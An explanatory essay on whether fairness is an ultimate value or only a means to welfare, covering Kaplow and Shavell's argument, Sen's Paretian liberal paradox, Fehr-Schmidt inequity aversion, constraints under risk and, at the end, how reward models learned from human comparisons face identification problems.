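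They also object that a tiny change in benefits can reverse a hybrid's answer. Suppose an unfair policy costs each person the equivalent of $1,000. If everyone receives a tiny fraction of a cent more than $1,000 in return, the unfairness counts for nothing. If one person instead receives exactly $1,000, the unfairness counts in full, and the policy may be unacceptable. But consent often makes this kind of difference. A man may refuse to sell his car for £1,000 but accept £1,001, and it would be theft to take the car without his agreement and leave him £1,000.

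Their answer is that waivers in Craswell's theory are automatic. An analyst works out whether each individual gains, without asking any of them. One person falling a billionth of a cent short can therefore hardly be a serious wrong. This is a good reply to imaginary waivers, but it doesn't apply to real ones.

Even rejecting continuity may not let a defender of fairness avoid the theorem's conclusion. Woo (2018) calls continuity "problematic" but proves the same result from a weaker assumption, which rules out scoring methods that magnify small errors.

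Beyond these technical points, Kaplow and Shavell also think that a theory of fairness that would sometimes recommend making everyone worse off has a deeper fault, which the hybrids don't correct by making an exception for those cases. They compare the hybrid to a moral theory that applies different principles on Tuesdays. The comparison isn't quite right, because a case in which everyone gains differs from other cases in a way that could matter morally. If everyone gains from an unfair policy, perhaps nobody will want to complain, but people who lose from one may well want to, and fairness may be the best ground they have.

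Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title as the 2001 paper, raise a different problem, about what the theorem means by "welfarism". They agree that the theorem holds for a single society whose members have fixed preferences. But specialists in social choice, the theory of how to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking, usually use the term in a stronger sense, which requires the same method of combining welfare whatever people's preferences are. Suppose one country gives extra weight to the worst off, another just adds up everyone's welfare, and some fact unrelated to welfare explains the difference. Each country uses only information about welfare in its own decisions, but the overall approach isn't welfarist in the stronger sense. Ruling out such an approach takes further assumptions, such as independence.

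Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree in their reply, but say that this is irrelevant to their purpose. People who believe that the punishment should fit the crime want it to fit in their own society. They would not be satisfied if every society considered only welfare and societies differed only in how they added it up. This seems right, and it means the theorem still applies to retribution, rights and promises as most people understand them.

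### Which way of adding up welfare

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that it is odd to define fairness in a way that leaves out most of distributive justice, and odder to write a long book on the subject without saying which distribution is best. Kaplow and Shavell admit that they don't say which distribution is best, but they reply that distributive justice is a subject for other books and that their claim concerns the prior question of whether anything besides welfare should count at all.

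In *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?*, Farber (2003) considers this omission a fundamental flaw. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 2 units of welfare and another gives them 5 each. An evaluator who adds up welfare chooses the unequal policy, because 12 is more than 10, while one who cares most about the worse-off person chooses the equal policy. Both are welfarists, and the Pareto principle cannot settle their disagreement, because each policy is better for one of the two people. Welfarism therefore gives no answer until someone chooses how to combine people's welfare, and Farber argues that they must make this choice on grounds other than welfare.

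If Farber is right, even a welfarist relies on some idea of what is fair between people. But this doesn't help the retributivist much. An idea of fairness can guide how we compare people's welfare without implying that a thief's suffering is good because he deserves it.

Waldron suggested that rules about who should pay whom in a particular dispute might be parts of a full theory of distribution, useful until someone works out the rest. A rule that injurers compensate victims would fit if victims were usually poorer. Kaplow and Shavell had considered that possibility for accident law and found the rules a poor guide to distribution. They added that taxes and benefits usually deal with inequality more directly.

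Taggart (2016), in an article also called *Fairness Versus Welfare*, concludes that the Pareto argument gives no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics. One reason to agree is that proving two principles conflict doesn't show which one to give up. Someone who is sure of the Pareto principle has to give up fairness as a separate principle, at least if she accepts the other assumptions, but someone equally sure that punishment should fit the crime can take the same proof to show that the Pareto principle has exceptions. Kaplow and Shavell also have other arguments, including that they searched at length for a convincing reason to value retribution and, they say, never found one. But a person who values something for its own sake may have no further reason to offer, and a welfarist will also run out of reasons if someone keeps asking why welfare matters.

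### Two people and one book

Rights can also conflict with the Pareto principle in a way that doesn't depend on continuity. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that this conflict arises even if people have hardly any rights. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people whom Econlib calls Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd. Either Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

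| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would prefer that nobody read such a book, but he would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would like it even more if Prude had to read it.

Now give each man the right to decide whether he himself reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Prude would rather not read it, so it is better that nobody reads it than that Prude does. Lewd would rather read it, so it is better that Lewd reads it than that nobody does. If we respect both rights, Lewd gets the book. But both men would prefer that Prude read it, so by the Pareto principle it is better that Prude reads it than that Lewd does. This completes a circle:

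nobody reads it > Prude reads it > Lewd reads it > nobody reads it

Whichever outcome we choose, another is better, either because a right requires it or because both men prefer it. Sen's result therefore means we have to give up even these small rights, give up the Pareto principle, or deny that the method has to work whatever preferences people have.

One way to take the third course is to ignore nosy preferences, those about what other people do. If only each man's wishes about his own reading count, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, and the conflict disappears. Kaplow and Shavell object more generally to ignoring preferences about other people. Doing so would exclude love for one's children and concern for people in distress, and it is unclear who should decide which of these preferences to keep. It would also exclude most tastes for fairness, since these are usually about how other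 people fare. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds that the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom leads to a version of the same paradox, and suggests that restricting which preferences people may have is not an easy solution.

Chang would let the two men bargain. Lewd is free to read the book and will do so unless they reach a deal. Prude can therefore offer to read it himself if Lewd promises not to, and both will be happier. If Lewd couldn't read the book's language and had no way to learn it, he would have nothing to give up, and Prude wouldn't read the book. So whether Prude should read it depends on whether Lewd could. Kaplow and Shavell find this kind of dependence on a third option absurd, but here it looks quite reasonable. The bargain may be hard to enforce, though, because someone would have to make sure that Prude was really reading.

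Sen's example also shows that counting tastes for fairness as welfare doesn't remove the conflict. The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser made this point against Kaplow and Shavell, who replied that they had never supposed otherwise. Suppose Lewd has a mild taste for letting people choose their own books but enjoys the thought of Prude reading this one more. Both men's rankings then stay the same, so the circle remains.

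### What this implies about people's values

None of these arguments shows that people value fairness only as a means. In a passage that Taggart quotes, Kaplow and Shavell call their thesis "entirely normative in nature". The thesis is about what analysts should weigh when they recommend laws. If people valued fairness only for its effects on welfare, they would drop it in the symmetric case, and there would be no conflict to warn about.

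The symmetric case could therefore serve as a removal test. A researcher could tell people that strict liability would leave everyone in the town 10 better off, and then ask which rule they want. Those who still chose negligence would be giving up welfare for the sake of fairness, provided that they believed the figures. Those who chose strict liability would be harder to classify. They might value the negligence rule only as a means. Or they might value it for its own sake and still think that people may waive it when everyone gains, as Chang does. A second case in which strict liability raised total welfare but left a few people worse off would help to separate them. Someone who cared only about the total would choose strict liability again, whereas someone who thought in terms of waivable rights might return to negligence. (A welfarist who gave extra weight to the few losers might do so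 as well, so the losers should start out better off than everyone else.)

Kaplow and Shavell explain the appeal of fairness by saying that people learn or inherit social norms, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty when they break them. They think these norms exist because they promote welfare in everyday life, so it would be an "ironic mistake" to pursue them in law at the expense of welfare, though individuals should go on following them. Like Baron's argument that people should endorse only norms about consequences, their account leaves open whether someone who has learned such a norm values it only as a means.

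The idea of a taste for fairness creates a different problem when economists use it to describe behavior. Suppose a woman votes for the negligence rule although she knows it will cost her 10. An economist could say that she must get at least 10 units of satisfaction from living under a fair rule. If she would give up 1,000, he could say that she gets at least 1,000. Because he counts whatever she cares about as part of her welfare, no vote could count against the claim that she cares only about welfare, and the claim no longer predicts anything about what she will do.

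Kaplow and Shavell are more careful than this imaginary economist. They say that the strength of such tastes is an empirical question. They also say that a view about fairness with no desire behind it, such as a wish to avoid guilt, is an opinion on policy or ethics and not part of the person's well-being. So on their own account, people can make judgements of fairness that aren't tastes. (The phrase itself has attracted criticism. Farber's list of critiques of their book includes one by Ward Farnsworth called *The Taste for Fairness*.)

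A researcher could tell a taste from such an opinion by supposing that the woman is about to emigrate and will never learn which rule the town adopted. If she only wanted the pleasant feeling of living under a fair rule, she should stop caring. If she still wants the town to adopt the negligence rule, she wants the rule itself to be fair. This test works only if welfare depends on what people experience. If welfare includes the satisfaction of every preference, whether or not the person learns of it, her wish still counts as part of her welfare after she emigrates, and no test can separate the two. Kaplow and Shavell's description permits either reading. They mention people who feel better for *knowing* that criminals get what they deserve, but they also include anything else that people value.

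Kornhauser similarly complained that Kaplow and Shavell treat judgements like raw tastes. Someone who chooses vanilla over chocolate because she thinks it is healthier can be mistaken in a way that someone who just prefers vanilla can't. Kaplow and Shavell replied that they do allow for mistakes. For example, a crowd may want to lynch the suspect after a horrible crime and later regret it, so an analyst shouldn't take what the crowd says at the time at face value.

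But they also say that a mistake about morality differs from a mistake about health. Someone who unknowingly eats poison will suffer whether or not she finds out, while someone who wrongly believes she did the right thing feels as good as if she were right, unless someone corrects her. Suppose the crowd never learns that the suspect was innocent. Its satisfaction counts in favour of punishing him, while his suffering and the distress of a woman who knows the truth count against it. She would probably find this a strange way to take account of her view, since she objects because the man did nothing wrong, not because punishing him would upset her.

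## How to represent ultimate values in a model of preference

An economist can model a woman's objection to punishing an innocent man in at least four ways. He can count her distress as a loss of welfare and weigh it against the satisfaction of the crowd that wants the man punished. He can add a term that makes any outcome worse if an innocent man is punished in it. He can add a term that counts only the punishments she helps carry out. Or he can remove such punishments from her options before she chooses. The four models often predict the same choices, but they assume different things about what she values.

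Welfare and preference are easy to confuse because economists use the word "utility" for both, as *Lessons from economics* points out. When economists add up everyone's utilities to judge a policy, they mean people's welfare. But in economic theory, utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In that second sense, "fairness raises her utility" means only that she prefers fair options, whether or not they are good for her. Below, w stands for welfare and U for a number that represents preferences.

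### Welfare alone, or welfare and fairness

Schafer (2011), in *Welfare Analysis of Legal Rules*, sets out the two functions that Kaplow and Shavell compare. With welfare written as w, they are:

W(x) = F(w₁(x), w₂(x), …, wₙ(x))

Z(x) = F(w₁(x), w₂(x), …, wₙ(x), x)

Here x is a full description of the situation, w₁(x) is the first person's welfare in that situation, and F is some way of combining the results. In W, the facts matter only through their effects on people's welfare. Z also includes x on its own at the end, so two situations can get different scores even if each person is equally well off in both.

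W suits someone who values fairness only as a means. It needs no term for fairness, because people's welfare already includes any peace or cooperation that fairness brings. Adding a term would count those benefits twice and lead the economist to predict, wrongly, that this person will keep making sacrifices for fairness after the benefits have gone. Z suits someone who has fairness as an ultimate goal.

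A taste for fairness, in Kaplow and Shavell's sense, belongs inside w with a person's other sources of satisfaction, but in practice it is easy to leave out. Schafer complains that Kaplow and Shavell define welfare to include such tastes but then use total cost as a proxy for welfare when they analyse accident law. An analyst who did this in the town where everyone disliked paying for blameless accidents would choose a rule that nobody there wanted.

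### A term for unequal shares

The best-known fairness term comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two people, their formula is:

U₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The first person receives x₁ in money and the second receives x₂. The weight α measures how much the first person dislikes having less than the other, and β how much she dislikes having more. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no greater than α.

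Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game is offered 2 of 10 francs. If she accepts, the proposer gets 8, so she is 6 behind and her utility is 2 − 6α. If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore refuses when 2 − 6α is less than 0, or α is greater than 1/3. If α is 0.2, she accepts because her utility is 0.8, and if α is 0.5, she refuses because accepting would give her −1.

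More generally, she refuses any share below α / (1 + 2α). With an α of 0.75 she refuses shares below 30 per cent, and with an α of 4 she refuses shares below about 44 per cent. This threshold rises with α but always stays below half, so she never refuses an equal split.

The formula also shows why a proposer's offer is poor evidence of what he values. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half because he would rather share the money. One with a β below 0.5 offers as little as he thinks the responder will accept. If he knows her α is 0.75, he offers 3 francs to avoid a refusal.

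People who care a lot about equal shares can also behave as if they didn't. Fehr and Schmidt describe a market experiment in which nine people each offered to share a sum of money with a tenth, who could accept only the highest offer. In each of four countries, competition drove the offers up within five or six rounds until the tenth person got everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts this for any values of α and β. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each would rather outbid the others and end up with more than they do. A researcher who saw only this market might conclude that nobody cared about fairness.

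### What the weights leave open

A positive α doesn't show why someone dislikes having less than others. Fehr and Schmidt say their model is "silent" on this. She may care about inequality directly, or she may see a low offer as a sign of bad intentions and want to punish the proposer. They describe an experiment by Blount in which either the proposer or a random device chose the offer. Some responders refused unequal offers even from the device, but responders generally demanded more when the proposer had chosen.

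Suppose a responder refuses less than 2 francs out of 10 from the device and less than 3 from a person. Her α is 1/3 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. Since a given offer creates the same inequality in both cases, the extra weight must come from something other than inequality, probably her view of the proposer. Even the 1/3 might reflect a purposive value, for example if she wants equal shares because she has to keep working with the other player.

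Assuming that β is less than 1 excludes some real behaviour. A person with a β above 1 would throw away a franc of her own to reduce her lead over someone else, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. Yet the children did roughly this when they had a spare item thrown away instead of keeping it.

The formula also covers only the gaps between a person and others, so Fehr and Schmidt call it self-centred. An outsider dividing money between two strangers would have no reason under this formula to prefer equal shares. To model an outsider who cares how the money is divided, an economist would have to add a term for the gap between the strangers, and perhaps compare each share with what that stranger deserves instead of with an equal split.

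### A taste for the act itself

In the impunity game, a refusal costs the responder her 2 francs but leaves the proposer with his 8. Her utility from accepting is still 2 − 6α. Her utility from refusing is now −8α, because she has nothing and is 8 behind. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, which is positive whatever her α is, so the model predicts that nobody will refuse.

But a minority of people do refuse, as Buskens and colleagues and *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* report. Raising α can't explain these refusals, because it makes the gap of 8 even worse for the responder. Any other term that depends only on the final amounts also fails to explain them if it treats an outcome as worse when the responder is poorer and the gap is wider.

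One solution is to subtract an amount, d, from the utility of accepting an unfair offer. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* suggests that people who refuse in the impunity game do not want to be part of an unfair interaction, and d would represent that wish. The table shows how d changes the two games.

| | Utility if she accepts 2 of 10 | Utility if she refuses | She refuses when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
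| Ultimatum game | 2 − 6α − d | 0 | d is greater than 2 − 6α |
| Impunity game | 2 − 6α − d | −8α | d is greater than 2 + 2α |

Someone with an α of 0.2 refuses in the ultimatum game only if d is more than 0.8, and in the impunity game only if d is more than 2.4. The model therefore predicts that refusals will be less common in the impunity game but won't disappear, which is what the experiments found.

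This success is worth less than it seems, because d was added to explain the very refusals it now predicts. A better test would estimate d from one set of offers and use it to predict the responses to another. If d is 3 and α is 0.2, the responder should refuse 2 francs in the impunity game but accept 3, because d would then have to be more than 3.6. (This assumes that she dislikes accepting both offers equally. If she minds the less unfair one less, she has even more reason to accept it.)

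A term d for the act treats not taking part as something she wants for its own sake. But d could also stand for pride, anger or the guilt she expects to feel, with the same value in each case. If she would happily accept after taking a pill that removed the guilt, she refuses in order to avoid a bad feeling, and the model should count d as a loss of welfare.

### Tossing a coin for one dose

Some preferences about fairness can't be represented by any function of who ends up with what. The nurse described earlier has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients, Ann and Ben. She thinks it would be equally good for either to get the dose, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. The economist Peter Diamond made this kind of preference famous in 1967.

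The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the nurse's utility is 10 if Ann gets the dose and 10 if Ben does. Then the utility of tossing a coin is:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10

This is the same as for giving the dose to Ann, so the theory rules out a strict preference for the coin. Changing the numbers doesn't help as long as the two outcomes are equally good. A penalty for inequality doesn't help either, because in every case one patient gets the dose and the other gets nothing.

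The reason is an assumption close to what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the dose, which is as good as giving it to her outright. If it lands tails, Ben gets it, which is just as good. Tossing the coin therefore seems to have no advantage.

Diamond was criticizing a well-known argument by John Harsanyi. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from little more than expected utility theory, impartiality, and the principle that an option is better if it gives each person better prospects. Anyone who shares the nurse's preference has a reason to doubt that expected utility theory applies to society's choices in the way Harsanyi's argument requires.

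The usual fix is to describe the outcomes in more detail. "Ann gets the dose because the nurse picked her" and "Ann gets the dose because she won a fair toss" become different outcomes, and the nurse can prefer the second. If she assigns a utility of 12 to Ann getting the dose by winning a fair toss, and the same to Ben getting it that way, tossing the coin has an expected utility of 12, which is higher than that of picking either patient.

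An alternative is to keep the simple outcomes and assign value to the patients' chances, for example by multiplying them. Picking Ann scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing the coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But once the coin has landed heads, Ann's chance is 1 and Ben's is 0, so giving Ann the dose scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25. The nurse would therefore keep tossing forever. With the more detailed outcomes, she stops after the first toss because giving the dose to the winner of a fair toss is already worth 12.

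But if getting the dose by winning a toss counts as a different outcome, getting it on a Tuesday might too. With enough of these details, the theory can fit any choices, so it predicts nothing. To avoid this, the economist has to decide in advance which details can matter to the nurse, and use the same ones in every case.

There is also a technical problem. Expected utility theory derives utilities from preferences among gambles, which should include a gamble that is certain to end with Ann winning a fair toss. That gamble is impossible, because a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair, so the theory would have to use the nurse's preferences about something that cannot happen.

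Finally, the value of an outcome now depends on what else might have happened. Expected utility theory normally excludes this dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same difficulty arises for reckless acts. If a man drives drunk past a child and misses her, some people will say he wronged her by endangering her. For them, his drive home is not equivalent to one that was safe all along, even though both ended without harm.

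A preference for the coin doesn't prove that fair chances are an ultimate value either. Baron noted that equal chances give both people some hope, which may itself be worth something to them. Suppose the drug is worth 10 to each patient, and a half chance of getting it is worth 6. Tossing the coin is then worth 12 in total, compared with 10 for picking someone, so even a function that includes only welfare ranks the coin higher. If uncertainty upsets the patients so much that a half chance is worth only 3 to each, the coin is worth 6 in total, and the same function ranks picking someone higher. An economist should add a term for fair chances only if the nurse still wants to toss the coin when neither patient will know there was a chance of getting the drug.

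### Choices that depend on the menu

Suppose Maya is the first to choose a bedroom in a shared house with a small, a medium and a large room. She takes the medium room because she doesn't want to take the best one. If the large room were too damp to use, she would take the small one for the same reason.

No set of numbers for the three rooms fits both choices. The first requires the medium room to have a higher number than the small one, and the second requires the opposite. Maya breaks a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contraction consistency. Under this rule, an option that is acceptable in a larger set is also acceptable in any smaller set that includes it. Amartya Sen called choices like Maya's menu-dependent. They look inconsistent only if we assume that she cares about nothing except the rooms.

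An economist can model her choices in two ways. He can subtract a penalty from the value of the best room available. Suppose the small, medium and large rooms are worth 10, 20 and 30 to her, and the penalty is 15. With all three available, they score 10, 20 and 15, so she takes the medium one. With only the small and medium rooms available, they score 10 and 5, so she takes the small one. Or he can filter out the best room and assume she chooses the most comfortable of the others, which predicts the same two choices.

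The models make different predictions when the medium room is valuable enough. If it were worth 40 and the large one were still unavailable, the first model would score it at 25 and predict that she takes it. The filter would still predict the small room, because it treats modesty as a constraint, whereas the first model lets her weigh it against comfort.

Neither model shows why she is modest. She may think it wrong to take the best for herself, or she may want her new housemates to like her. If she would take the best room when her housemates believed the landlord had assigned it to her, her modesty is a means to being liked.

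Many everyday constraints also have exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against jumping a queue, partly so that AI systems could represent such rules. They analysed 301 people's judgements about 25 situations at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. A customer who has dropped his spoon can probably go to the front to get another, but someone who wants a soda probably can't, even if serving her takes no longer than handing someone else a glass of tap water.

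Awad and colleagues model these judgements with conditional preferences, such as "I prefer red wine to white if there is meat". They asked people how long each queue-jumper would delay the queue, how much he would gain, and what would happen if everyone could do the same. Such a model can represent when people think the rule against jumping the queue applies. But if people allow exceptions whenever the benefit outweighs the delay, they may want the rule only for its benefits. To find out, a researcher would need to ask whether jumping the queue still seems wrong when it delays nobody.

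### Constraints and small risks

A penalty can represent either a goal or a constraint, depending on whose acts it covers. Consider again the bystander who could kill one innocent person to stop a killer from killing two. Suppose that each death counts as −1 for her and that each killing carries a further penalty of 5.

| | She kills one | She refuses, and the killer kills two |
| --- | --- | --- |
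| Penalty for all killings | −1 − 5 = −6 | −2 − 10 = −12 |
| Penalty only for her own killings | −1 − 5 = −6 | −2 |

Suppose a person can prevent others from committing a few killings by killing one person herself. She will do it if the model penalizes all killings, because her goal is then to reduce killings, but she will refuse if the model penalizes only the killings she commits. The second penalty produces a threshold constraint, because she would still kill one person to save seven.

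An absolute constraint needs something stronger, but an infinite penalty fails whenever an action carries any risk of breaking the constraint. Even a one in a billion chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. Driving a friend to the airport could kill a pedestrian, so the model would rank it no higher than murder.

Strict priority is better. The person first compares each option's chance of violating the constraint, and considers everything else only to break ties. This ranks the drive to the airport above murder. But it also forbids the drive if staying at home is even slightly safer for pedestrians, however much the friend needs to catch the plane. It forbids a 1 per cent chance of a violation whenever another option has a lower chance, even if millions of people will die as a result.

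The same problem arises for anyone who believes that the state must never punish the innocent. If a country holds 10,000 trials a year, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of convicting an innocent person, it will convict about ten innocent people a year. Strict priority would require the country to close its courts, since any trial could convict an innocent person. Hardly anyone who objects to punishing the innocent wants that.

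Most people would instead say that a small enough risk is acceptable. A model can include this as a threshold, such as 1.5 per cent, below which the constraint doesn't apply. Any particular number seems arbitrary, but Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate a worse problem with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop each skier only by shooting him. He believes he should shoot someone doing this on purpose, but must never shoot someone doing it innocently.

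Suppose each skier has a 1 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. That is below the threshold, so the marksman may shoot either skier alone. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent, which is above the threshold, so he may not shoot both.

He could reply that each shot is a separate act with its own acceptable risk. But then the number of bullets would matter, which is hard to believe. If he had only one bullet and could line up the skiers so that it hit both, that single shot would be forbidden, although two shots with the same results would be allowed.

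Other philosophers have suggested applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 1 per cent risk of being killed while innocent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Huemer objects that this allows someone to spread a risk over many people. A threshold of 1.5 per cent would permit exposing 1,000 innocent people to a 1.4 per cent risk of death each, which would kill about 14 of them, but would forbid exposing one person to a 1.6 per cent risk.

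A final option is to keep ordinary expected utility but cap the total value of good consequences. In an example from the Stanford entry, saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. But a 1 per cent chance of killing one has an expected value of only −10, which saving enough lives can outweigh.

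Suppose that saving n lives has a value of 100 × n / (n + 10), and that each percentage point of risk has a disvalue of 10. Saving one life is worth about 9, so it doesn't justify the 1 per cent risk, but saving two is worth about 17 and does. A 5 per cent risk has a disvalue of 50, so the person would need to save more than ten lives to justify it. A 10 per cent risk has a disvalue of 100, which the value of saving lives never reaches, however many are saved. The marksman can shoot both skiers, because saving twenty lives is worth about 67 and the two risks have a combined disvalue of 20.

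This is probably the most plausible model of an absolute constraint under risk, but it gives odd results when many lives are at stake. Saving 990 people for certain is worth 99, while a 98 per cent chance of saving a billion is worth just under 98, so saving the 990 ranks higher. Someone who cares about both constraints and lives may well reject that ranking.

### Writing any moral view as a ranking of outcomes

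An economist can turn almost any moral view into a ranking of outcomes if the description of an outcome can include who did what, and how. Philosophers call this consequentialising, and it is associated with James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, among others. For example, the economist can represent a person's rule against killing by ranking every outcome in which she has killed someone below every outcome in which she has only let people die. If she always does what leads to the best outcome in her ranking, she never kills.

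The result is less consequentialist than it looks, because people can rank the same outcomes differently, whereas ordinary consequentialism gives everyone the same ranking. Suppose Ann can kill one person to stop Ben from killing two. Ann ranks her killing one as worse than Ben killing two, while Ben ranks his killing two as worse than Ann killing one.

The ranking may also need to change over time. Suppose Ann has set a bomb that will kill two people tomorrow, and the only way to stop it is to kill someone today. If her ranking just counts her own killings, she should kill today, because one is fewer than two. If she thinks that she must not kill even to prevent her own later killings, she has to rank killing one person today below killing two tomorrow. But if tomorrow she can again kill one person to prevent herself from killing two later, she will then have to rank tomorrow's killing below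 the two later ones.

The philosopher Campbell Brown has argued that consequentialising has limits. For example, suppose a man has made solemn promises to two people and can keep only one promise. Some people think he does wrong whichever he keeps. No ranking can represent this view, because one option must rank at least as high as the other, and consequentialism never counts choosing the best option as wrong.

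Generosity raises a similar difficulty. Many people think that giving a kidney to a stranger is better than keeping it, but not required. A single ranking can't represent both judgments if people must choose the best option, because ranking giving first makes it compulsory and ranking the two equally means giving is no better. An economist could add a second ranking for what is permitted, but then a single ranking would no longer explain the whole view.

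As with the nurse's coin, allowing outcomes to include more details lets a ranking fit more views, so we learn less about a person from their ranking.

### Why a function that fits does not reveal a goal

The usual argument for utility functions starts from a person's choices and proves that, if they are consistent in certain ways, there is a function whose expected value is highest for the options she chooses. As the Stanford entry explains, this is a mathematical claim about the structure of the choices. It doesn't show that she is trying to increase whatever the function measures, or that she chooses an option because it has the highest number.

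If a commuter always sits in the same seat, his choices fit a function that assigns a high number to that seat. He may have no goal in sitting there, and may never have thought about it. Similarly, if a doctor never lies to patients, her choices fit a function that subtracts 1,000 for each lie she tells. She need not have the goal of keeping the total subtracted small, and may never consider lying at all.

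The same function can also fit people who hold a value in different ways. One doctor refuses to lie because she thinks exceptions would harm her patients, and another because she thinks lying is wrong in itself. If neither is ever sure that an exception would be harmless, the penalty of 1,000 fits both perfectly. Only a removal test would separate them. If the first doctor lied in that test, the economist would have to replace the penalty for lying in her function with a concern for her patients' welfare.

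A good fit is more informative when the economist fixes the outcomes and weights before using them to predict the result of such a test.

### Matching test results to models

It is safest to start with welfare alone and add another element only when a test result requires it. The table lists the main results, assuming that the person believed the story and had time to think. Many people's preferences will require more than one row, such as those of a judge who weighs desert against safety but will never convict the innocent.

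| What the person does | Model to use | Status it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drops the value when its benefit has gone, or when she can get the same benefit another way | Welfare alone, with no separate term | Purposive, or possibly ultimate on condition that it is useful |
| Stops caring when she will never learn the result or feel bad about it | A taste inside her own welfare | Purposive, as a means to feeling better |
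| Keeps to the value without the benefit, and will commit one violation to prevent two | A term for the total amount of fairness or the total number of violations | Ultimate goal |
| Refuses to commit one violation to prevent two, but agrees when the stakes are high enough | A finite penalty on her own acts | Ultimate threshold constraint |
| Refuses however much good a certain violation would do | A filter on her options, strict priority, or a limit on how much good consequences can count, depending on which risks she accepts | Ultimate absolute constraint |
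| Doesn't mind which of two people gets something but wants a fair draw, even if neither will know about it | Outcomes that include how the person was chosen | Ultimate goal of fair treatment, or a constraint against playing favourites |
| Changes her choice between two options when a third becomes available, even in private | A penalty or filter that depends on the whole menu | Probably a constraint, unless the third option gave her new information |
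| Refuses an unfair offer in private, although this makes the shares more unequal | A cost for taking part | Ultimate, unless she refuses out of anger or to avoid guilt |

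## What choices reveal about ultimate values, and what AI preference learning assumes

Removal tests take effort to set up, so economists and AI developers usually work with ordinary choices. But in those choices, the fair option also tends to be good for people, so even a long, accurate record of what someone chose may not show whether she cares about fairness, welfare or both.

### Two models that fit the same choices

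Suppose a town councillor compares many pairs of budgets and says each time which she prefers. A common way to model her choices is the Bradley–Terry rule, which takes its name from two statisticians. It gives each option a number, its reward, and predicts that she will choose the first option over the second with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the first option's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, P is 0.5, and as d grows, P approaches 1.

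In Model A, she cares only about welfare, which has a weight of 2. In Model B, welfare and fairness each have a weight of 1. The table shows how likely she is to choose the first budget under each model.

| First budget's welfare, compared with the second | First budget's fairness, compared with the second | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 higher | 1 higher | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 higher | The same | 0.88 | 0.73 |
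| The same | 1 higher | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 higher | 2 lower | 0.88 | 0.27 |

When welfare and fairness both rise by 1, d is 2 in model A (2 × 1) and also in model B (1 × 1 + 1 × 1), so the predictions are identical. If all her comparisons are like this, even ten thousand of them would establish only that the two weights add up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 would fit equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

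When welfare rises by 1 and fairness falls by 2, d is still 2 in model A but −1 in model B, so even one such choice helps distinguish them. Suppose we initially think the two models are equally likely. If she rejects the unfair budget, the probability of model B rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86. If she accepts it, the probability of model A rises to 0.77.

Even if model B predicts her choices best, fairness may not be an ultimate value for her. She may expect unfair budgets to cause strikes, and the welfare figures may leave out the harm that strikes do. A third model, with a weight of 1 for welfare and 1 for peace, would make the same predictions as model B as long as peace and fairness rise and fall together. To tell these two models apart, we would have to run a removal test by offering her an unfair budget that couldn't cause a strike.

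Allowing for her mistakes adds another difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI researchers usually multiply rewards by a number, β, for how reliably a person chooses what she thinks is better. With two options, this gives the Bradley–Terry rule with β × d in place of d. Her choices depend only on this product, so we can't tell from them whether she has a welfare weight of 2 and a β of 1 or a weight of 1 and a β of 2. β could even be negative. A councillor with a welfare weight of −2 and a β of −1 would want people to suffer but keep choosing the wrong budget by mistake, and her choices would match model A exactly. Nobody would believe this about her, but only because of what we already assume about people. The paper cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out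 hypotheses of this kind.

### How AI developers learn a reward from comparisons

Developers of language models often train them with the same rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developers then train a neural network, called a reward model, to score answers so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities match the marks as closely as possible. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly. (A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but makes a similar assumption about people's choices.)

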